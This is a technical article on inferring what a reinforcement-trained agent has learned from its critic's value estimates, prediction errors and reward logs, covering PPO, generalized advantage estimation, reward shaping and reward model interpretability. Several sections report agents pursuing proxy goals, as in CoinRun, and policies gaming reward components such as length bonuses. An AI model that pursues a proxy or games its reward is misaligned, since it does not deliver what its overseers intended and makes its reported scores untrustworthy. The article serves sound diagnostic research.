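# Diagnosing what a reinforcement-trained agent has learned from its value estimates and reward signals

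## Rewards, value estimates and prediction errors in a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system called an agent learns by trial and error from a number that scores its actions. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games, to make simulated robots walk and, since about 2019, to tune large language models. Training produces a network that acts, but no readable statement of what the network has learned to pursue. Three records from training provide evidence about this: the rewards the agent received, the rewards a second network learned to predict, and the errors in those predictions.

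### States, returns and values

A state *s* is the situation the agent faces at one step, and an action *a* is what it does there. The agent chooses actions using its policy, π, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state. After every action, the environment moves to a new state and the training process assigns a reward *r*, a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many runs, or episodes, it learns a policy something like "on when below 70".

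A reward scores one step. Training tries to raise the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps in the future counts as 8.1. Rewards much further away than 1/(1−γ) steps hardly count, so γ = 0.99 gives the agent a horizon of about 100 steps.

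Chance enters both the policy and the environment, so the return differs from run to run, and the useful quantities are averages:

- The state value V(s) is the average return from state s when the agent follows its policy from there on.
- The action value Q(s,a) is the average return when the agent first takes action a in s and follows its policy afterwards.
- The advantage is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

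A game character stands at the edge of a pit, with a coin worth 10 beyond it and no discounting (γ = 1). If the character jumps, it reaches the coin four times in five, so Q(jump) = 8. If it walks, it falls in and gets nothing, so Q(walk) = 0. The current policy jumps three times in four, so V = 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 0 = 6. The advantage, Q − V, is therefore +2 for jumping and −6 for walking.

These values depend on the policy as well as the state. If the character learns to jump every time, V at the edge of the pit rises from 6 to 8, although the game has not changed. The true value of a state, which a network can only estimate, is the reward the current policy would collect from it on average, and this may be far less than a better policy could collect.

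### One round of actor-critic training

Actor-critic methods train a policy network, or actor, alongside a critic network that estimates V for a given state. The running example here is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that PPO became one of the most popular algorithms of its kind, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it in essentially its original form.

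A round begins with the policy acting. Several copies of the agent run for a fixed number of steps while the training program logs states, actions, rewards and the critic's estimates. From the log it computes a prediction error for every step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the critic's output and s′ is the next state. The first two terms are the forecast after seeing the result of the step, and the last is the forecast before it. A positive δ means the step went better than the critic predicted. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 6 to the edge of the pit and 8 to the far side. If the character jumps across and receives no reward, δ = 0 + 8 − 6 = +2. A step with no reward can therefore produce a prediction error when the critic's value estimate changes.

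That +2 is also the advantage of jumping. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that δ equals the advantage on average if the critic is exactly right. If the critic is wrong, that average is generally wrong too. For example, if the critic valued the far side of the pit at 5 instead of 8, the error would be −1, and an update based on it would make jumping less likely even though jumping is the better action.

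Generalized advantage estimation, the method of that 2015 paper, limits the damage by looking further ahead. When one adds up successive errors, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel and real rewards take their place. The method adds them with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The hat marks an estimate. At λ = 0, only the error δₜ remains, which has little noise but is biased by the critic's mistakes. At λ = 1, the sum equals the actual return minus V(sₜ), so the critic's mistakes no longer bias the policy update, but the estimate includes all the randomness in the rest of the episode. Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models. The table shows one lucky run in which the character jumps, dodges an enemy and takes the coin.

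| Step | V before | Reward | V after | δ | Â, λ = 0 | Â, λ = 0.95 | Â, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 6 | 0 | 8 | +2 | 2 | 3.85 | 4 |
| Dodge | 8 | 0 | 9 | +1 | 1 | 1.95 | 2 |
| Take coin | 9 | 10 | 0 (end) | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 4 in the top right corner is higher than the jump's true advantage of 2 because this run happened to end well. A run in which the agent jumps and then dies would give −6, and the average over many runs is 2. With the mistaken value estimate of 5 on the far side, the jump's estimated advantage is 3.70 at λ = 0.95, compared with −1 at λ = 0.

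Schulman and colleagues point out that if the aim is to maximize the undiscounted total reward, setting the discount γ below 1 introduces bias however accurate the critic is, while setting λ below 1 does so only when the critic is inaccurate. γ also sets the scale of the critic's value estimates. A value of 5 may mean a likely reward soon or a larger one far off.

Next the advantages move the policy. The update raises the probability of actions with positive Â and lowers that of actions with negative Â. PPO makes several passes over the same batch, during which the policy drifts away from the version that gathered the data, so the algorithm tracks the ratio ρ of the action's new probability to its old one and maximizes the average of

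min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Â )

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε = 0.2, once a good action has become 20% more probable than it was, the objective goes flat and the push stops. The same happens to a bad action after a 20% fall. If the policy has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the unclipped term and the correction goes through. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint.

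The critic learns by ordinary regression, which reduces the squared difference between V(s) and a target. In the usual implementation, the target is the advantage estimate plus the old value estimate, which for the jump above is 3.85 + 6 = 9.85. Unless λ = 1, that target includes the critic's own estimates of later states. This is known as bootstrapping, and it lets an error in one state's estimate spread to neighbouring states. In some designs the actor and critic share layers, and the program adds their losses. After each round, the program discards the batch and the new policy starts acting. The new policy's true values differ from the old one's, so the values the critic has to estimate keep changing.

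The policy alone chooses actions, so the critic is not needed after training, and developers normally discard it at deployment. An analyst who wants the value estimates therefore needs a saved training checkpoint. Any findings from those estimates are about the critic, which never chose the agent's actions.

### Reward paid, reward expected, goal pursued

People often confuse three questions: what the agent was rewarded for, what return its critic predicts, and what goal its policy pursues. The reward function and the reward log establish what the agent was rewarded for. The critic's value estimates and the prediction errors are evidence about what return it predicts. The most direct evidence of what the policy pursues is behaviour, mostly in situations where two candidate goals would lead to different actions. Training may never have included such situations.

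The standard demonstration comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They had learned to pursue a proxy goal, going right, in place of the reward it had accompanied in training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

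Two of their other experiments show how little we can infer from the reward log about what an agent has learned to pursue. One agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials (excluding those where the red line blocked the way), though its rewards had not favoured colour over shape. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though spare keys earned no reward.

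Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. It occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new setting, yet its path is better explained by assuming that it is optimizing a goal than by assuming an arbitrary policy. Several goals may fit the same path. "Run to the tall wall" explains the CoinRun behaviour about as well as "go right", and it took further experiments to favour "go right".

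Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that even a clever agent probably will not end up pursuing reward itself, at least under policy-gradient methods such as PPO. These methods use reward to make certain actions more likely in certain situations. If a robot earns reward for binning rubbish, the update strengthens whatever computations led to the binning, such as recognizing rubbish and grabbing it. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot already had them and they contributed to the binning. Selection for high reward does not single out reward-seekers either. If an agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for seeking reward.

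One theoretical objection is that some algorithms provably converge on the policy that earns the most reward. Turner answers that the proofs require exploration so thorough that no real-world agent could survive it, but grants that other kinds of algorithm might behave differently. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's view that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. CoinRun does not settle this disagreement, because its agents could get at the reward only through the coin. It does establish the weaker point needed here, that a known reward function and a capable agent are not enough to determine the agent's goal.

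The critic cannot supply the missing evidence either, because it learns to predict return from the same limited set of situations as the policy and can learn a proxy of its own. Langosco and colleagues found that in CoinRun the policy had learned to move in a particular direction, while the critic had learned to value a particular location. A high value estimate near the end wall is good evidence that the critic predicts reward there, but it does not explain why the policy runs that way.

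### How language models fit the scheme

For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. Within a single reply, the next state is the old text plus the new token, so this step involves no chance and Q(s,a) = r + γV(s′) holds exactly. If the critic were perfect, δ would equal the advantage at every token.

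The reward usually comes only at the end of the response. A reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences, scores the finished response, or a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code. Because the score applies to the whole response, practitioners nearly always set γ = 1. In Lambert's example, a response earns 0.73 on its last token and 0 on the others, so every token has the same target, 0.73. The critic's estimates rise from 0.45 near the start to 0.73 at the end, so the advantages shrink from 0.28 to 0.

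The full reward commonly combines the score with a small penalty at each token for drifting away from the starting model. The critic then learns to predict the score minus the penalties still to come. That alone makes it a mistake to read the critic's output as "how good the model thinks this answer is".

A PPO critic for a language model is typically another copy of the language model, so it takes a similar amount of memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), popular for training models to reason, has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and gives every token in a response the resulting advantage. Lambert notes that this saves memory and avoids training a value function on top of a language model, a task with no established best practice. A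 model trained with GRPO therefore has no learned value estimates to examine, only rewards and behaviour.

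## Telling what the agent expects from the errors it receives

If a training run used a critic, the critic's prediction errors provide evidence of what it learned to predict. For example, suppose an agent starts in state A and moves to state B, after which the episode ends. It earns no reward for leaving A and a reward of 1 for leaving B. Each state has only one action, and the transitions and rewards are deterministic, so without discounting (γ = 1) both states have a true value of 1.

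The critic here is a table with one entry per state, and both entries start at 0. After every step, it shifts the entry for the state the agent has just left by a fraction of the prediction error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The fraction α is the learning rate, here 0.5. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this rule as TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning. The table shows five episodes of the chain. In the fourth, the experimenter withholds the reward.

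| Episode | δ on leaving A | V(A) afterwards | δ on leaving B | V(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no reward) | 0.375 | 0.6875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |
| 5 (reward again) | −0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.71875 |

In the first episode the critic predicts no reward, so the whole reward appears as an error at B. By the third, the error at B has shrunk to 0.25, and an error of 0.5 has appeared at A, where the agent has never received a reward, because A leads to B and B now has a positive value. With more ordinary episodes, both errors would fade to 0 and both values would settle at 1. A log from late in that run would therefore show almost no errors, just like the log of an untrained critic in a task that never gives a reward.

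Withholding the reward distinguishes these two cases. When the agent leaves B without a reward in episode 4, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, which is the critic's estimate for B with its sign reversed. With an untrained critic, the error on the same step would be 0. In the next episode, the error at A also becomes negative because the estimate for B has fallen.

The error isolates V(B) only because B is the last state. In the middle of an episode, δ also contains γV(s′), so to get the estimate for a middle state, an experimenter has to end the episode there as well as withhold the reward. The experimenter should also freeze the critic during the test, since a single unrewarded visit halved V(B) in the table. Anyone with a checkpoint of the critic can query V(B) directly, so the test is useful when only the errors are available.

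In a table, one can also recover the error by dividing the change in the estimate by the learning rate. V(B) rose by 0.125 in episode 3, which is the learning rate times the error of 0.25. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, show that this does not hold for other kinds of critic. For a linear critic updated on one step at a time, the change divided by the learning rate equals the error times the squared length of the state's feature vector. With nonlinear layers or batches of steps, the result differs further from the error. They tracked this gap on a pendulum task and on the Atari game Breakout, with four runs each. The gap was larger for more nonlinear networks (in Breakout they compared 0.4 million parameters with 6.7 million) and narrowed as learning converged. Comparing two checkpoints of a network is therefore a poor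 way to reconstruct the errors between them. Saving the transitions and computing every δ with one frozen critic is safer.

### Separating the critic's inconsistency from chance

The chain has no randomness, but most environments do. The game character at the edge of the pit, for example, jumps three times in four. A correct critic values the edge at 6, the far side at 8 and the bottom of the pit at 0, so every jump produces an error of +2 and every walk an error of −6. These errors average to 0, since 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0, even though no single visit to the edge produces an error of 0.

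This suggests splitting each logged error into two parts:

δ = m(s) + (δ − m(s)), where m(s) is the mean of δ over visits to s

The mean m(s) is the critic's systematic inconsistency, the average difference between its estimate for s and the reward plus its estimate for the next state. The rest of each error averages to 0 and comes from chance in rewards, transitions and the policy's choice of action. For the exact value function, m(s) is 0 in every state, as Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026) note in *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics*.

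Averaging the errors over repeated visits separates inconsistency from chance, because the chance part of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Suppose that leaving B gives a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, instead of a steady 1, and that the critic is frozen at V(B) = 0.875. The errors are now +1.125 and −0.875, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 1. After 16 visits, the average has a standard error of 0.25, twice the size of the inconsistency. After 256 visits, the standard error is small enough that 0.125 is two standard errors from 0.

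Looking at the size of individual errors does not reduce the work. The mean squared error in this example is 0.125² + 1, or about 1.016, and more than 98% of that comes from the coin. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same decomposition to criticize prioritized experience replay, a popular training method. The method stores past steps and reuses those with the largest errors most often, on the theory that the critic has most to learn from them. It therefore favours noisy steps even when the estimate is already close to right. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) likewise notes that a step's error can stay high after many rounds of training because the step is inherently noisy. An analyst who ranks states by the size of their errors to find what the critic has failed to learn will also favour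 noisy states, including those the critic already estimates well.

Averaging squared errors from single steps therefore overstates the inconsistency. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this bias the classic double-sampling problem. One remedy is to take two independent steps from the same state and multiply their errors. The random parts of the two errors are independent, so the product averages to m(s)².

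That remedy needs a simulator that can return to a saved state, because an agent in a large environment rarely visits exactly the same state twice. Without one, an analyst can train a second network to predict δ from the state, so that its output tends towards the mean δ for that state. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) describes a variant of prioritized replay that replaces the sampled error with an estimate of its mean for the state. An estimate that pools similar states is reliable only to the extent that their errors are similar. The analyst also has to keep the critic and the policy fixed while collecting data, or the average will mix the inconsistencies of several critics.

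One can also average the errors separately for each action. If the critic is right, each average equals that action's advantage, an identity that *Subjective functions* (2025) also states. If the critic makes the earlier mistake of valuing the far side at 5 instead of 8, jumping has a mean error of −1, and the mean for the edge as a whole is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−6) = −2.25.

When the mean is that far from 0, the action averages cannot safely be read as advantages, but the mean does not show which value estimate is wrong. Here the estimate for the edge was correct and the estimate for the far side was wrong. Comparing the two actions cancels any error in V(s), which affects both equally, but not the errors in V(s′), so the gap between jumping and walking comes out as 5 instead of 8.

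What counts as chance also depends on the critic's input. If B's reward alternated strictly between 2 and 0, a critic whose input is just "B" would produce the same set of errors as it did with the coin, and averaging them would treat a predictable pattern as noise. Plotting the errors in order would reveal the pattern. Zhang and colleagues propose a more general measure, in which they fit a single function over states to the errors and treat whatever it cannot explain as a sign that the state lacks relevant information. Random rewards would also leave an unexplained part, so a large one only hints at missing information.

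### Small errors and wrong values

Suppose the averaging is done and m(s) is close to 0 everywhere. It is tempting to conclude that the value estimates are accurate, but this doesn't follow. Write Δ(s) for the value error, meaning the critic's estimate minus the true value. True values satisfy their own version of the prediction equation with no error left over, so when one substitutes V = true value + Δ into the mean error, the rewards and the true values drop out:

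m(s) = γ × (average of Δ(s′)) − Δ(s)

The mean prediction error is the critic's mistake in the next state, discounted by γ, minus its mistake in the current state, so similar mistakes nearly cancel. If a critic's estimates are too high by 10 in every state of a never-ending task with γ = 0.99, its mean error is 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. When individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, distinguishing this mean from 0 takes about 400 visits to a state.

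If the episode ended, the error at the last step would be −10, because the value after that step is 0 by definition. With γ = 1, this critic's mistake would appear only at that step.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows how loosely the Bellman error is related to the error in the value estimates. The Bellman error is the mean prediction error with its sign reversed, computed for action values. The paper compares two critics that are each wrong by 1 everywhere, one always too high and the other too high or too low at random. At γ = 0.99 the first has a Bellman error of 0.01 and the second an average absolute Bellman error of 1, a hundredfold difference between equally inaccurate critics. The paper also proves that, under the policy's own distribution of states, the average size of the value error lies between 1/(1+γ) and 1/(1−γ) times the average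 size of the Bellman error. At γ = 0.99 the range is about 0.5 to 100, and the critic that was too high by 10 is at the upper limit.

The same problem appeared in experiments on simulated robots. Fujimoto and colleagues fitted value functions to a trained expert policy in several ways. Bellman residual minimization reduces the prediction errors directly by adjusting the estimates for both the present and the next state. Fitted Q-evaluation keeps the next-state estimate fixed and moves only the present one towards it. The table gives results for Humanoid, the two-legged robot, with value error as a fraction of the average true value. The noisy data came from a version of the expert that took a random action half the time, with further noise added to its actions.

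| Method | Training data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual minimization | Expert's own | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Expert's own | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Residual minimization | Noisy | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Noisy | 483.69 | 0.10 |

Of the four value functions, the one with the smallest prediction errors was by far the least accurate. Residual minimization can reduce an error by adjusting the next state's estimate to fit the current state's, which makes the two consistent without making either correct.

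Noisy data made this worse because it left out steps that the expert would take. In the chain, if the log contains the step from A to B but never the step out of B, a critic with V(A) = V(B) = 50 has no errors, because nothing in the data ties the estimate for B to a reward. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that whenever the data lacks a step the policy might later take, some value function fits the data perfectly but is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount about a state in the data.

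Prediction errors still carry some information about accuracy. Among value functions trained by the same algorithm, Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between Bellman error and value error on data from the policy itself. Falling errors within one run are therefore some evidence that the critic is improving, but comparing errors across different training methods is unsafe. None of these experiments involved a PPO critic. With λ = 0.95, PPO's targets contain much real reward, which probably constrains its estimates better than pure bootstrapping would.

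Later work has not shown that a small Bellman error proves a value function is accurate. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) reviews attempts to choose among value functions by their Bellman errors and finds mixed evidence. It concludes that this method generally needs stricter conditions than estimating each policy's return, although the method makes model selection simpler in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the Bellman error as a poor proxy for a value function's accuracy.

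### Checking the critic against Monte Carlo values

The surer way to find a value error is to measure the true value. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) gives the standard method, which is to start many runs from state s, follow the policy, and average the returns. This Monte Carlo value uses no estimate from the critic, so the critic's mistakes cannot bias it. Fujimoto and colleagues obtained their true values this way.

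The comparison is fair only if the runs match what the critic was predicting. The policy has to be the current one, with its weights frozen and its actions still sampled as they were in training. Always taking the most probable action would make it a different policy with different values. The discount and the reward, including any penalties, also have to be the same.

The drawback of Monte Carlo estimates is that they need many runs. From the edge of the pit, the return is 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 4.9. Estimating the average to within 1 (two standard errors) takes about 96 runs, and estimating it to within 0.1 takes about 9,600. Bista lists trusting Monte Carlo estimates too early as a common mistake in the field.

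If a task never ends, the analyst also has to cut each run off somewhere. At γ = 0.99, the rewards after step 460 can contribute at most about 1% of the largest possible value. Checking 1,000 states with 100 runs of that length from each takes 46 million steps.

The training log may be enough to tell whether the critic's estimates are too high or too low on average. Every logged state already has one return, the reward the agent went on to collect. If the returns are as noisy as those at the pit, averaging return minus estimate over 9,600 separate episodes gives the overall bias to within 0.1, with no new runs. Overestimates in some states can cancel out underestimates in others, so it helps to group the states first, for example by the size of the estimate.

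This average is closely related to the prediction errors because, as the derivation of generalized advantage estimation showed, the discounted sum of a frozen critic's errors along a run equals the return minus V(s). For the critic that was too high by 10, an average error of −0.1 per step adds up to −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10. The overestimate is visible only when the errors are summed over a long run.

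Checking a particular state requires returning to it, which is usually possible in a simulator but usually not with a physical robot. A language model's state is just text, so researchers can restart from any point in a response, and some have tested critics this way.

### Where reward ends and expectation begins

Even unlimited data leaves one ambiguity in the prediction errors. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to every state, with Φ = 0 at the end of an episode. Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward on each step and subtract Φ(s) from each value estimate. The new prediction error is

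[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ

Every term in Φ cancels at each step, whether or not the critic is accurate, so averaging cannot distinguish the two descriptions. The next table shows this for the chain, with the critic frozen after three episodes. Each pair of numbers lists A first, then B.

| Φ | Rewards | Value estimates | Errors | Reward at B in the withheld test | Error at B in that test |
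|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.875 | 0.375, 0.125 | 0 | −0.875 |
| 0.5, 0.875 | 0.375, 0.125 | 0, 0 | 0.375, 0.125 | −0.875 | −0.875 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.125 | 0.375, 0.125 | −1 | −0.875 |

The top row is the original chain. In the middle row, the critic predicts zero, and the agent receives two small positive rewards in normal episodes and a negative reward in the test. In the bottom row, normal episodes give no reward, but the critic predicts negative rewards that do not arrive. All three produce the same errors, including the −0.875. The experimenter could infer an expectation from that error earlier only because they knew that the reward on the step was 0. Someone who has only the errors could equally well conclude that the agent expected zero reward and received a negative one.

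The middle row sets Φ = V, which is possible for any critic. Schulman and colleagues point out that the transformed reward then equals the prediction error. Any log of prediction errors could therefore also be the reward log of an agent whose critic always outputs 0.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) applies this transformation to reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide a slow learner. Careless additions can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle and ended up riding in circles, because it received extra reward for moving towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away. An extra reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) removes this incentive to circle. With γ = 1, for example, the additions around any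 closed loop sum to 0.

Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that no other form guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to the full set of reward changes that preserve a task's optimal policies.

Watching the agent's behaviour does not resolve the ambiguity either. Schulman and colleagues show that shaping lowers the true state value and the true action values by the same Φ(s), so every advantage is unchanged. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two agents that keep tables of action values. One receives shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with its action values higher by Φ(s) in every state. He proves the stronger result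 that the two agents make identical updates throughout learning if they go through the same sequence of experiences.

The proof is by induction. At the start neither table has changed. If the changes so far are equal, the two update rules produce the same error, by the cancellation above, so the next change is equal too. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, it does not alter which action looks best or by how much. The usual rules for choosing actions therefore give both agents the same probabilities. An observer with a complete record of errors and actions from the first step onward could not tell whether an agent earned extra reward for approaching a goal or started with high estimates near it.

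Wiewiora's proof covers agents that store their value estimates in tables, and *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict. In a neural network, each update also changes the estimates for other states, so the two agents could diverge as they learn. The link between shaping and starting values still matters in practice, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows in a 25 × 25 grid world, where the benefit of shaping depends on the initial action values. The cancellation does not depend on any of these conditions and is exact for any frozen critic, including a neural network.

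Shaping also changes how to read a critic's output. If a designer shapes the chain with Φ = 1 in both states, a fully trained critic will output 0 everywhere, even though the agent earns the original reward every time. A flat or falling value estimate near a goal may therefore mean only that the shaping terms already account for the goal's reward. Raw value estimates from two agents are comparable only if the agents' shaping terms match or the analyst can correct for the difference.

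The ambiguity disappears once the rewards are known. In an episode that ends, one can recover the value estimates from the errors by working backwards from the last step with V(s) = r + γV(s′) − δ. For the original chain, V(B) = 1 + 0 − 0.125 = 0.875 and V(A) = 0 + 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.5. Errors and value estimates together also determine the rewards. Errors alone leave one unknown number for every state. A researcher who found a signal resembling δ inside a policy network but had no record of the rewards would face this problem. A reward log removes the unknowns if it contains the rewards used in training, including all shaping terms and penalties.

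## Examining the reward signal itself

Besides helping to decode prediction errors, the reward log can help diagnose why an agent pursues the wrong thing. Training may have rewarded the wrong behavior, or the agent may have learned the wrong lesson from the rewards, and these problems need different fixes.

### Wrong reward or wrong generalization

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that can reach three places. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward function ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the place the user likes least. The error is in the reward function, which the agent has learned correctly.

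Suppose another agent trains on the correct ranking, but A is always reachable during training. It never has to choose between B and C, so it too might go to C once A is gone. Here the reward was right and the agent generalized wrongly. An analyst can't tell the two cases apart from behaviour alone, but can do so by comparing the reward for B with the reward for C. If the reward for C is higher, further training will only make the mistake more reliable, and the designer has to change the reward. If the reward for B is higher, the remedy is to train in situations where A is missing.

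The log of past rewards is often not enough to determine what the reward function rewards. In CoinRun, every rewarded training episode ended both at the coin and near the end wall, so the log is consistent with a reward for reaching either one. To find out which, the analyst has to run the reward function on a situation where the agent has reached only one of them, such as an agent at the wall with no coin.

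Bad behaviour may also mean that training failed. Gleave and colleagues point out that the usual check on a reward function, training a policy on it and watching the result, cannot distinguish a bad reward from a failed optimization. Scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function helps separate these cases. A high score suggests that the reward is at fault, a low score in the training situations suggests failed optimization, and a low score only in new situations suggests wrong generalization.

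### Splitting a logged reward

Most rewards in practice are sums of component rewards, and a log that keeps only the total discards the information needed here. Take a language model whose reward combines a final score with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reward model gives a response 0.8. For each token, the training program takes the logarithm of the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting model. These log-ratios sum to 6, which means the response is now e⁶, or about 400, times as probable as it was before training. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the total is

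0.8 − 0.05 × 6 = 0.5

A response with a score of 0.5 and no drift has the same total. If a run moved from one to the other, a plot of the total would stay flat, while separate plots of score and drift would show the score rising by 0.3 and the policy drifting a long way to achieve it.

The reward often has several components. The next table shows invented averages from a run on maths problems, where the designer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and adds small bonuses for using the right format and showing more working.

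| Training step | Correct answer | Format bonus | Length bonus | Drift penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.12 | 0.76 |

The total reward rises by about 60%, but the model gets no better at maths. It first learns the format and then learns to write more.

Averages can still understate a component's influence, because the policy update depends on differences between responses. Suppose GRPO samples four correct answers to one prompt, and each earns 1 for correctness plus a length bonus of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Length supplies only a fifth of the average reward of 1.25 but all of the differences. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so the longest answer gets an advantage of +1.34, however small the bonuses were. Each component's share of the variation within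 a group is therefore worth plotting alongside its average. That share is the component's covariance with the total reward, divided by the variance of the total, and the shares add up to 1.

The log should record each reward component before weighting, along with its weight, since some programs adjust the weights during training. It should also record any shaping terms separately.

If the reward model's 0.8 includes a length bonus, splitting the logged reward into its components won't reveal it, because the log records the model's output as a single number. The analyst then has to examine the reward model itself. Lambert lists length bias among the unexpected problems of training on human preferences, and calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

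### Early tests on learned reward models

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell made what they believed was the first attempt to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions. They trained networks to reproduce the known rewards of simple games from recordings of an expert policy. Some of the networks learned something odd, even though this task should be easier than learning from noisy human judgements.

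The researchers used three tools. A saliency map gives the gradient of the reward with respect to each input pixel. An occlusion map shows how much the reward changes when each region of the image is blurred in turn. They used both maps to form hypotheses, then tested these with counterfactual inputs built by hand.

In one small grid, the agent earned 1 for covering a goal block that appeared in one of two corners. Calculating this reward correctly requires an image from before the move, to show where the block was, and one from after it, to show where the agent is. The saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is, a shortcut that works in training because the agent hides the block by standing on it. Their edits to the images supported this guess.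 The network output nearly 1 when they deleted the block, although the agent had not reached a goal, and nearly 0 when they added a block in the other corner, although the agent had reached one.

A similar failure occurred in the Atari game Seaquest. The score display, which changes when the player earns a point, affected the predicted reward more consistently than any other part of the screen. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, so the network could not use it as a shortcut and relied on the ball instead.

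These failures did less damage than one might expect. When the researchers removed the score from Seaquest, the network's output became very noisy, but a policy trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for a policy trained on the true reward. With the score visible, the figures were 712 and 1,746, so the network did no worse relative to the true reward when the score was hidden. In a grid with two goal blocks, the other network's outputs were wrong throughout, but it still gave more reward for reaching a goal than for not reaching one, and the trained policy did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues described a level where this network would fail because it would reward the agent for touching an object that deletes every goal block.

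They concluded that these tools treat every change in output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 changes every output but not the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the outputs, yet it sends the agent to a different state.

### Turning a score into a sum of features

The same problem arises in reward models for language, which score text instead of pixels. One approach is the multi-attribute reward model, which predicts separate human ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity and takes a weighted sum. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) object that the ratings are expensive to collect and that each attribute's score is still opaque. A low helpfulness score, for example, does not show what in the text lowered it.

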